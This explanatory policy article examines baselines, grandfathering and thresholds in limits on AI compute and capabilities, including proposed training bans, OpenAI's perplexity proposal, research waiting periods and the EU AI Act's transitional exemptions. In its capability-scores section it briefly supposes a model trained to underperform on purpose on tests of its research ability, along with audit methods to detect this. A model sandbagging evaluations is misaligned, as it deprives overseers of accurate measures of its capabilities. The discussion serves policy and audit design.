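# Grandfathering and baseline rules for limits on AI compute and capabilities

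## What baselines and grandfathering clauses are

A baseline is the reference level a regulator uses to work out what a company or country has to do. If a government orders every factory to emit a fifth less sulphur than it did in 2020, each factory's 2020 emissions are its baseline. A grandfathering clause gives better terms to those who were already active when a rule was introduced than to those who start later. Regulators have long used both in pollution control and natural resource management. Anyone drafting a limit on artificial intelligence (AI) also has to choose a reference point, which could be an amount of computing, a score on a capability test, a date, or the safety practice of other developers.

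### Compute and frontier models

Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running an AI model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, distinguishes compute, the total number of operations a task has taken, from the speed of the chips, which is the number of operations per second. The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Large models need so many that the figures come in powers of ten (10²⁶ FLOP is a one followed by twenty-six zeros). One can also count chips over time, such as ten thousand chips of a given type for ninety days, and convert that into FLOP if one knows how fast the chips are and how busy they were.

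During training, a developer feeds a model large amounts of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. A long first stage, pre-training, builds general knowledge, and later stages such as fine-tuning adapt the model to particular tasks. Running the finished model, called inference, takes little compute per answer, but for a system with hundreds of millions of users the total can exceed the compute used in training by several orders of magnitude, according to the same article. There is also no agreed way to measure training compute. Most estimates count only the final pre-training run, not the earlier test runs or later fine-tuning, so two companies with the same chips and the same electricity bill could report quite different figures.

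A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability any model has reached. It stops being a frontier model when better ones appear, even if it hasn't changed. According to an estimate cited in the article, the compute used for notable and frontier models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and May 2024, so the compute a growing developer used last year may be a small fraction of what it uses this year.

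Capability depends on data and algorithms as well as compute, but regulators like compute because they can find it and count it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, whereas advanced chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, and a government can keep them from a particular buyer.

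### Thresholds and caps

A threshold is a level of compute or capability above which a duty or a ban applies. In the milder and more familiar use, developers above the threshold must meet certain duties but may then carry on. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* recommends that regulators treat a compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with developers reporting the model, testing it for dangerous abilities, and perhaps describing their safeguards. A cap is a threshold that imposes a ban. It may prohibit anyone from training a model above the ceiling, or require a company to stop once it has used up its amount for the year. A law could use the same number, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, either to require that developers notify the government of larger training runs or to ban those runs.

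Past use matters far more for caps than for rules about collecting or disclosing information. Huber (2011), in *Transition Policy in Environmental Law*, surveyed how American environmental statutes treat old and new polluters, and found that information rules usually treat incumbents the same as every other firm in the sector. Such rules are fairly cheap to obey, so companies have less reason to fight over them. A cap takes away something companies want, so they soon argue about how much each may keep.

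Some caps do not use a separate baseline for each company. A flat ceiling on the size of any training run applies equally to every company, whatever it did before. But the choice of ceiling can still reflect past training. If lawmakers set it at the size of the largest existing model, the company that built that model has already had the full benefit of the permitted scale, while its rivals still have to pay to reach it.

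### The three parts of a baseline

Every baseline has a quantity, a reference period and a rule that turns the amount for that period into an obligation. For example, if every developer must use a quarter less training compute than it used in 2026, the quantity is training compute, the reference period is 2026 and the rule is to multiply by three quarters. A drafter can change any of these parts without changing the others.

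If the baseline measures total compute instead of training compute, a company with a large customer business gets a larger allowance, because the compute it uses to answer customers also counts. The wording of the law's restriction determines whether the company may use that allowance for training. The choice of quantity also determines which kinds of restraint the figures reflect. Training compute, for example, doesn't distinguish a company that holds back a finished model for six months of safety tests from one that releases it immediately.

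If the drafter changes the reference period from 2026 to an average of the three years before it, companies that have not grown gain at the expense of those that have grown fast. A firm founded in 2026 has no earlier figure, so the law needs a separate provision for it.

The rule can be a percentage cut, a freeze, or a share of a capped total. It can also ignore the company's past use, as in a benchmark allocation, which gives each company an amount set by a common standard per unit of output. This requires a unit of output, which is easy to define for cement, measured in tonnes, but much harder for an AI developer, whose products include answers to customers, research results and the next model.

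Baselines do not have to involve compute. Lawmakers could forbid the release of any model that scores more than a set margin above the best model available on a given date, or could require every developer to take at least the precautions that careful developers were taking when the rule took effect. In the second case, the quantity is a list of practices, the reference period is the date the rule took effect, and the obligation is to do no less than the list requires.

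### Two senses of grandfathering

The word "grandfathering" comes from American state laws of the late nineteenth century that excused men from new voting tests if their forefathers had been able to vote before the Civil War. It now has two meanings in regulation, and writers often don't say which one they mean.

The first exempts whatever existed before the rule, either temporarily or permanently. For example, a law might require safety tests for all AI models above some threshold, except those already on the market on the day it takes effect. Stavins, in *Regulating By Vintage*, classes this as a form of vintage-differentiated regulation, in which the standard a unit must meet depends on when it entered service, and later units face stricter standards.

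Exemptions vary in how long they last. Some are permanent. Huber's example is the lawnmower, which its owner may keep running however strict the emission standards for new machines become. Others end on a set date. Owners of existing underground fuel tanks in the United States had until 22 December 1998 to upgrade or close them. Still others end when a particular event occurs. In Berkeley, California, a house has to meet energy and water standards once its owner sells it or carries out a major renovation. Huber notes that such triggers are weak because the owner often controls the event and can put it off. A developer whose old model loses its exemption upon "substantial modification" would have a similar incentive to argue that each update was a small one.

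In the second sense, called historical allocation, the rule applies to everyone, and the regulator divides a capped total in proportion to past use. If a government capped all training compute in the country, a company that had used 30 per cent of last year's training compute would receive 30 per cent of the permitted amount. Huber classes the pollution-control equivalent, free emission permits for existing plants, as financial relief, because the recipients could sell the permits at a market price. Newcomers have to buy the permits that incumbents received free.

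Baselines and grandfathering clauses both favor those who were there first. Damon, Cole and colleagues (2019), in *Grandfathering*, define the term as preferential treatment of existing users over new entrants because of their prior use. The case for grandfathering rests partly on fairness to people who invested under the old rules and partly on politics. After reviewing legal, economic and political-science work, Damon and colleagues conclude that it is sometimes the only way to get the affected parties to negotiate.

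Grandfathering also faces serious objections. Owners keep old equipment running because a replacement would have to meet the stricter standard, and new entrants start at a disadvantage. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, accept that some grandfathering is desirable but argue that without significant limits it creates bad incentives and cannot be defended as fair. Damon and colleagues find that grandfathering removes the incentive to reduce early in anticipation of regulation, which is the objection most relevant to AI.

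### The company that cuts first

Suppose two developers use the same amount of compute. One becomes worried about safety and cuts its use by a quarter, while the other carries on as before. A year later, a law orders every developer to cut its compute use by a quarter from last year's level.

The second company goes down to three quarters of its original compute, the level at which the first company had already been working voluntarily for a year. The first company now has to cut another quarter from its reduced figure, which leaves it with nine sixteenths of its original compute. The second company therefore ends up with a third more compute than the first. If the first company had waited for the law, the two would have ended up with the same amount.

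The percentages probably understate the difference. A company that cuts voluntarily will tend to drop its least useful work first, so a second cut of a quarter hurts it more than the first did. If companies may trade their allowances, the rival also has more to sell. Legislators can write such a rule in good faith, since "a quarter less than last year" sounds like equal treatment and in a narrow sense it is.

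In an industry that grows this fast, early restraint may just mean not growing. Suppose two companies start with equal compute, and the cautious one holds its compute constant for a year while its rival's grows fourfold. If the same law then cuts both by a quarter, the rival keeps three times the original amount and the cautious company keeps three quarters of it. The ratio is still four to one, because a percentage cut preserves the proportions of the reference period, and the law now makes it hard for the smaller company to catch up.

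A company that expects this has less reason to hold back. In *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, Costello and Grainger study firms that expect a market in resource rights. They find that this expectation has first-order effects on welfare before the market opens.

Early restraint can bring other rewards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argues that responsible practices attract good recruits and that other companies then copy those practices. He is describing his own firm, and his claim concerns hiring more than compute, but if he is right, a developer that loses out under a bad baseline because of its early restraint would recover some of that loss through hiring.

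Whether the cautious company loses under the law itself depends on how the law is drafted. Drafters can choose a reference period from before the voluntary cut. They can also disregard each company's own past by applying one ceiling to everybody or using a benchmark allocation. Or they can keep the recent baseline and add an early-action credit, an extra allowance for restraint shown before the rule, although somebody then has to verify what the company would have done otherwise. If the regulator later resets the baseline to each year's lower figure, a company that beats its target this year gets a harder one next year, which economists call the ratchet effect.

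An earlier reference period is the simplest of these remedies on paper, but it is awkward to use for AI. At growth of four to five times a year, a figure from two years ago is between a sixteenth and a twenty-fifth of the current one, and a limit set a quarter below that earlier figure would shut down most of what the industry does. A regulator could avoid this by using the earlier year only to set each company's share of a total chosen for the present. But companies that were small or did not exist then would get little or nothing.

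Exemptions for existing models can also hurt a cautious company in another way. Suppose two developers finish comparable models in the spring, and a law exempts everything released before 1 July. One developer releases its model in May and is exempt. The other spends the summer on further tests and releases in August, so its model counts as new and is subject to every duty in the law. The outcome depends on whether the exemption is based on the date training ends or the date of release.

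By late 2026 such cases were no longer only hypothetical. In September the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), and OpenAI paused work on its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). On 30 November Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until January at the earliest, according to Lotz (2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Both companies were also asking for limits that would bind their competitors too. OpenAI wanted shared standards so that progress could continue without "putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*). If a later law took the end of 2026 as its reference period and counted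 only training compute, a postponed training run could lower a company's allowance. If the law counted all compute, and the company had meanwhile used the chips to serve customers, the delay might make no difference. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say in its post where the first limit should be set or who would check that developers kept to it.

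## What the limit measures and whether it moves

A limit on AI can apply to the compute used to make a model, to what the finished model can do, or to the age of the models a company uses in its own research. In each case the developer sees the figures first and can make them look better than they are. The choice also affects how long the limit stays strict. The same number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year, so a compute limit that is strict when a legislature passes it may not be strict three years later.

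### Counting training compute

Developers and outside analysts estimate the compute in a training run from either the chips or the model. An H100, a common Nvidia chip for AI, can perform about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. Ten thousand of them running for ninety days, with 40 per cent of that capacity doing useful work, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate from the model uses the rule of thumb that training takes six FLOP per weight for each token of data, a token being a word or part of a word. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate from the chips includes crashed and repeated work if the developer reports those hours, while the estimate from the model leaves it out.

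The developer has the records for both methods, and a cloud company that rents out chips knows how many it supplied and for how long. Everyone else knows more about who owns the chips than about what the chips are computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. To find out what the chips are computing, the international proposals it reviews rely on inspectors, on rerunning some of the declared work, or on cryptographic proof of what a developer trained.

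Even an honestly reported count of training compute can understate a model's ability. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. If the large model took 10²⁶ FLOP and the small one 10²⁴, the small model counts for a hundredth as much, although it has gained some of the large model's ability. Fine-tuning causes a similar problem when a second company improves a finished model and reports only the compute it added. A developer can also improve a model's answers by running it for longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total.

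A wider counting rule could deal with some of this, for instance by adding the large model's compute to the small one's. But if a developer distils one large model into twenty small ones, it's not obvious whether each one's total should include all of the large model's compute or a twentieth of it.

### Lines in law and proposed bans

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), the Biden administration chose the same figure for its AI Diffusion Framework. The run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP worked out above would exceed the European threshold but not the Californian one, though neither law bans training above its threshold.

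The proposed bans come from drafts for international agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals, four of which, all from 2025, would ban training models above a set level. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues, sets the lowest level. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets one ten times higher. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would allow much larger runs but require a licence well below the banned level.

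| Proposal | Training ban above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Ban on computing speed above (FLOP per second) | Licence or monitoring of speed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² | none given | 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none given | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second |
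| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |

A limit on computing speed can matter more than a limit on total compute. Chips running at 10¹⁹ operations a second, the speed limit in Miotti and colleagues' plan, would need over three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so a developer would reach the speed limit long before the limit on total compute. At Aguirre's speed limit of 10²⁰ operations a second, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take about four months.

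Companies have already released models that exceed the thresholds of the two lower bans. Kumar and Manning cite estimates that, as of April 2025, about thirty public models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and two exceeded 10²⁶. Negotiators who chose either threshold would have to decide whether to exempt the existing models above it.

### How a fixed compute line loosens

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. Suppose a government bans training above 10²⁵ FLOP. At that rate, three years later a developer could stay just under the limit and build a model that would have taken about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the ban began. To keep the same cap on capability, the government would have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

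The limit can't keep falling indefinitely, because small computing sites are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites with 10,000 H100s if nobody was trying to hide them, but that detection gets much harder below that size. A hundred H100s fit into a twelve-metre container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside. If those chips did useful work 40 per cent of the time, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than ten months. So the strictest ban in the table already depends on controlling clusters the size of a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips from the factory whatever the threshold, since so few firms make them, but they see the chips already in circulation as the weak point.

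A compute cap might also slow improvements in algorithms, and therefore how quickly the limit loosens, because researchers need compute to test new methods. Barnett tested this idea on 36 past innovations in pre-training that were used in two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the operations in the original paper's experiments where he could. He then worked out how many of the 36 would have fitted under caps of different sizes.

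A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 techniques, as would a limit of eight H100s per developer. Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations, in many cases because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers only had to run a short test. The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, which is 1/25,000 of the lowest proposed ban threshold.

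The study probably underestimates how much compute innovations need. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and often the later work of checking that a method still helps in a large model. Barnett also looked only at open models and only at pre-training. But researchers under a cap would be more careful with their compute, so more innovations might still have been made than his count suggests. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount of compute, the amount has grown about 2.5 times a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. Barnett thinks a cap at that level might slow research, but he concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A drafter would be unwise to count on them to do so.

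### Why more models cross it anyway

As algorithms improve, developers can train better models below a fixed compute limit. They also train with more compute, so more of their models exceed it. If the limit is a ban, the main worry is what developers can build below it, but if exceeding it only triggers a duty, the main worry may be that regulators have too many models to examine.

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed fixed compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They assumed that total AI compute would grow about fourfold a year, that developers would use 40 per cent of it to train released models (30 per cent from 2027), and that they would divide this share between large and small models much as they did from 2017 to 2023. They expect between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶ FLOP, with a median of 81. These 90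 per cent intervals are wide, but even the low figure for 10²⁶ is more than twenty times the two models above that threshold in April 2025.

The EU was the first to face this problem. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold in the coming months. The threshold dated from 2023, and the rules were due to become enforceable in August. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Companies want rules they can plan around, which is hard if the threshold changes every year.

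Kumar and Manning note that the EU can raise or lower the threshold. Raising it would save a lot of work on models that are no longer exceptional. However, it would also free a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 from scrutiny, even though that model can do more than one trained with the same amount in 2023. There is a case for lowering the threshold if the danger depends on what a model can do, but regulators should raise it if they mainly want to examine the newest and least understood models.

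### A tenth of the largest run

Legislators could avoid repeated amendments by defining the threshold as a fraction of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run. Their median is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around such a steady number. But the number is steady partly because they assume developers will keep dividing compute between the largest model and the rest as they did in the past. If one company pulled far ahead, fewer models would meet the threshold. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, and a company that kept it secret would keep the threshold too low.

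Suppose the largest known run is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and safety duties apply to developers above a tenth of that, 5 × 10²⁵. The leading company is considering a run five times as large as the current record. Going ahead would raise the line to 2.5 × 10²⁶ and exempt a rival planning a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would otherwise have to comply. The leader is above the line either way. Its restraint therefore keeps the line low for everyone, whereas under a percentage cut from each company's own past use, a cautious company would only get a smaller allowance. However, any other company can still raise the line with a larger run.

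The same formula stops the limit from moving when it defines a ban. If nobody may exceed a tenth of the largest run to date, nobody can lawfully set a new record, so the limit stays at a tenth of the largest run from before the law took effect. If the company behind that run had done a smaller one, the limit would be lower for everyone, including that company. A cap that is supposed to rise would have to be higher than the record, say twice the largest run, so that each new record would permit a larger one.

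### Capability scores

A limit on capability doesn't loosen as algorithms improve, because it applies to what a model can do, however the developer achieved it. Distilling a model into a smaller one doesn't avoid the limit either, because the same tests apply to the smaller model. The difficulty is measuring capability. One candidate measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, scores 144.6, and OpenAI's o3, released that April, scores 147.1. If a law set the limit at 146, only o3 would exceed it. But the 90 per cent intervals run from 142.6 to 147.3 for Gemini and from 145.3 to 148.5 for o3, so the true score of either model could be above or below the limit.

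The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Gemini's interval is nearly five points wide, which equals four months of progress at that rate. A company that had to stop work because it crossed the limit would have good grounds to dispute such an imprecise measurement.

Outsiders can test a released model, but the developer may have a better one that it uses only internally. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, recommends that auditors also see evaluations of internal models, ideally including some tests that companies haven't seen. A developer might still train a model to deliberately do badly on tests of its research ability. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the model on research tasks to see whether its performance jumps, and by having AI systems review the company's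 work for signs of such training. Testers also have to set how long a model may work on each problem, because a developer can lower the score by giving it less time.

Tests also become outdated. The benchmarks researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 had become too easy by about the time of GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A law that names a particular test will eventually need a new test, and regulators will have to decide which score on it corresponds to the old limit.

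### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In that post, from 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a measure that he thinks will last longer. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. The tester shows it a long text that it did not see in training, notes the probability *p* it gave to each token that actually came next, and calculates

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln *p*

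where N is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. Lower is better. Assuming natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 37 per cent on (geometric) average. At 0.76 the figure is about 47 per cent.

On OpenAI's main dataset, its own internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that the company's models developed "transformative capabilities" in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. He expects more new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

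Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to pass it until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit. The limit would therefore move when safety research succeeded, regardless of the date or the size of the leading developer's latest model. A common limit is also reasonably fair to companies that hold back early, because a company that stops at 0.80 while its rival goes to 0.76 could still go as far as the limit later. The Business Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* pointed out that Pachocki left both the first limit and the starting date open.

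The post acknowledges four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. It doesn't measure any task people care about. Developers use different training and test data, which makes their scores hard to compare. They also split text into tokens differently, and shorter tokens are usually easier to predict. Microsoft could report a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because OpenAI let it use the test set and the two companies split text the same way. A developer could also appear further from the limit by testing on text its model predicts poorly.

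Perplexity also misses improvements made after pre-training, which is probably its most damaging weakness. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI taught its models to reason at length before answering during that time, and a perplexity limit would have captured almost none of that progress.

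The remaining weakness is that nobody knows the lowest score, or floor, a model could reach. No model can predict a text perfectly, and gains get harder as the score nears the floor. If the floor were 0.50, improving from 0.76 to 0.70 would close about a quarter of the remaining gap. If it were 0.65, the same improvement would close more than half. Equal steps in the limit could therefore permit larger and larger jumps in ability.

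A perplexity limit has a clear advantage over a compute limit, because more efficient pre-training lowers a model's perplexity even if the compute stays the same. An employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, made this point in a personal capacity, and thezvi quotes it with approval. Anthropic prefers capability tests, but thezvi complains that it hasn't named a specific measure.

### The age of the model used for research

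AI companies increasingly use their latest model to help develop the next one. A waiting period slows this down by making them use an older model for a while. Amodei proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for models with "significantly greater capabilities", which a government agency could extend. AI Futures Project suggests nine months from the end of training. Neither rule limits how capable a new model may be, so the best model that is old enough to use improves as the frontier advances.

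A model's age is easier to measure than FLOP, but the developer has the training records and decides when to call a model finished. It could declare training over to start the waiting period, then continue fine-tuning. It could improve a model in small steps, none "significantly greater" than the one before. It could also distil a new model into an older one and claim the older model's date. Auditors would have to check what the company's models were doing and decide what counts as AI research, which AI Futures Project thinks is feasible with some practice. The group would ideally exempt safety research and testing from the wait, but not if companies could use the exemption to avoid it.

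Two papers estimate how much time such a wait would gain, using the AI Futures Project's simulation of how AI speeds up its own development. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) looks at when AI would fully automate AI research and when it could do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) looks at superintelligence. Both included the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily.

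| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. He assumed that the longer wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, which he calls generous. Both sets of estimates rest on the same simulation, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Lifland also modelled a six-week postponement of one pre-training run while other research continued, and found a delay of only two or three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher.

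Gould and Bostock say a 60-day wait has a modest effect because researchers carry on with a model only slightly behind the newest one. At 14 points a year on the Epoch index, 60 days of progress is about 2.3 points, which is less than the uncertainty in many models' scores, while nine months is about ten points. If AI research sped up sharply, a model of the same age would be further behind, so the wait would have more effect when progress was fastest. AI Futures Project argues that people who doubt such a speed-up should have little objection to the rule, because they would expect it to be only a small burden.

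Under this rule, a company that delays its own model loses only about as much time as it delayed. Suppose only models that finished training at least nine months ago may assist research. A company that finishes training on 1 November 2026 can use its model for research from 1 August 2027. If it had postponed training and finished on 13 December, it could use the model from 13 September, about six weeks later. Its rivals might have the better research model for those six weeks, but the law wouldn't reduce what the company could do afterwards. If it instead finished on 1 November and spent six weeks on safety tests before release, it would lose no time, because the nine months count from the end of training. If the law counted from release, those tests would delay its use of the model by six weeks.

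## Exemptions for existing models and systems

When an AI law takes effect, companies and public bodies are already using many models and products that were not designed to meet its requirements. Lawmakers can give the owners extra time to comply or exempt the older products permanently. The European Union's AI Act does both in the same article.

### Article 111 of the AI Act

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can do many kinds of tasks. A high-risk system is a finished product that uses AI for a sensitive purpose, such as ranking job applicants, or as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Article 111 covers models and systems that were on the market before their rules applied. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed parts of Article 111.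 The table follows the amended text in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

| What was on the market | Before | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Must comply with the rules on marking their output by 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems for sensitive uses | 2 December 2027 | Exempt unless their design changes significantly |
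| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Exempt unless their design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | As for other high-risk systems | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| Parts of certain large EU IT systems | 2 August 2027 | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |

Providers of the general-purpose models, meaning the companies that put them on the market, get a delay but must eventually meet the same duties as everyone else. High-risk systems for private customers have an exemption with no end date, but the Act's outright bans still apply to them. From 2 December 2026, the bans cover systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, however old the system is.

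The 2026 amendment also enlarged the exempt group. The European Union's *Article 111, EU AI Act* (2024) originally set the cut-off for high-risk systems at 2 August 2026. The amended version ties the cut-off to the date the high-risk rules begin to apply, so postponing the rules also postponed the cut-off. A company that makes recruitment software now has sixteen more months to put a product on the market and keep it outside the rules indefinitely, and a company that makes medical devices has two more years. The new wording refers to a single date for a chapter whose parts start at different times, but the natural reading is that each kind of system goes by the date of its own rules.

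Legislators postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were behind schedule. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that they separated these changes from a larger package so that the new deadlines would take effect before the old ones, which they did by six days. Missing standards are a good reason to give companies more time, but a weaker reason to permanently exempt products sold in the meantime. Legislators could have kept August 2026 as the cut-off for the exemption and given later products a deadline to comply, as they did for general-purpose models.

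The exemption also covers units sold after the cut-off, unlike the one in Huber's lawnmower example, where the owner may keep an old machine running but new machines have to meet the new standard. According to a recital (an explanatory note) in the European Union's amendment, once one unit of a high-risk system is lawfully on the market before the cut-off, the company may keep selling other units of the same type and model. It needs no new certificate as long as the design stays the same. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a company with one customer in November 2027 could have a thousand customers for the exempt product by 2030. A competitor that first sells a similar product in January 2028 must meet every requirement.

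### When a delay outlasts the model

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers have two years from then to bring models already on the EU market into compliance, but newer models must comply as soon as they enter it. Providers must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those whose models pose systemic risk must also evaluate them, report serious incidents and keep them secure.

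In practice the gap is closer to one year. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that the Commission could not fine anyone until 2 August 2026. From then on it could fine the provider of the newer model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, while the provider of the older model had another year to comply.

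The delay also comes with a small permanent exemption. Under the guidelines, providers of older models don't have to retrain them or make them "unlearn" material if past actions can't be undone, if information about the training data is missing, or if recovering it would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify these cases. The exemption seems sensible, since a company can still write a missing document in 2027 but may not be able to reconstruct what it collected from the internet in 2022.

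Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI released o3 in the spring of 2025, so both models fall under the August 2027 deadline if they were on the EU market by August 2025. The frontier has recently advanced by about 14 points a year on the Epoch index. At that rate, a model left unchanged for the two years between those dates would fall about 28 points further behind. Developers will probably have withdrawn many such models by the deadline. A provider that withdraws a model before then presumably has nothing left to bring into compliance, so the delay works as a permanent exemption for that model.

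Eligibility depends on when the model was first supplied on the EU market. A developer that finished training in May 2025 but tested its model until September therefore missed the two-year grace period, as did one that launched in the United States in June and in Europe in the autumn. The guidelines also count internal use as supply if the company uses the model in processes essential to providing a service to others. A developer that was still testing its model might have met the deadline this way without a public release, but only by using the model before the tests were complete.

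The Commission promised to help companies that were training or planning models in August 2025 and expected difficulties, and to give particular consideration to those that had never put a systemic-risk model on the EU market. This helps newcomers, whom grandfathering usually disadvantages, but does less for an established developer that had held a model back for more testing.

### What ends an exemption

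An exempt high-risk system comes under the Act if its design changes significantly, but it is unclear how large the change must be. The article mentions only changes of design, while a recital in the original Act from the European Union (2024) also mentions changes of intended purpose. For example, a company that sells exempt software for ranking job applicants might later offer the same software to universities for ranking prospective students, which would change its purpose but not its design. Cobalt, a law firm, notes that the 2026 amendment does not define the necessary change either.

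Updates will probably cause the most disputes. Much AI software runs on a general-purpose model from another company, which will replace the model periodically. The seller of an exempt recruitment product may then have to switch to a new model with different strengths and errors, even though the rest of the product stays the same. The seller could call this maintenance. A regulator could reply that the product's performance depends mostly on the model, which seems the better argument.

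Whether a modified general-purpose model still counts as an existing model depends on who modifies it. The European Commission considers a model to begin with its large pre-training run, and counts everything the provider does to it afterwards as part of the same model. A provider can therefore release a model in July 2025, improve it heavily in 2026 and still have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's guidelines don't limit how much compute the provider may add. Developers have made large gains after pre-training, for instance by teaching models to reason at length, so a model that counts as old can be close to the frontier.

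If another company modifies the model, the Commission considers whether the change significantly affects the model's capabilities or risk. As a rough test, the company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For models with systemic risk, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, so the cutoff is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For other general-purpose models, the threshold is 10²³ FLOP, so the cutoff is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

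The European Commission set the threshold as a fraction of the original model's compute because the same change takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. It expects that few modifications currently meet the threshold. Its *General FAQ* adds that the guidelines are not legally binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

Treating the original provider differently from everyone else makes sense for assigning responsibility. The provider must already manage the risks of its own model, but it can't be expected to foresee what an outsider will do with a large amount of extra training. The distinction makes less sense for deciding which models count as old, because the same extra training, with the same effect on the model, ends the delay if an outsider does it but not if the original provider does.

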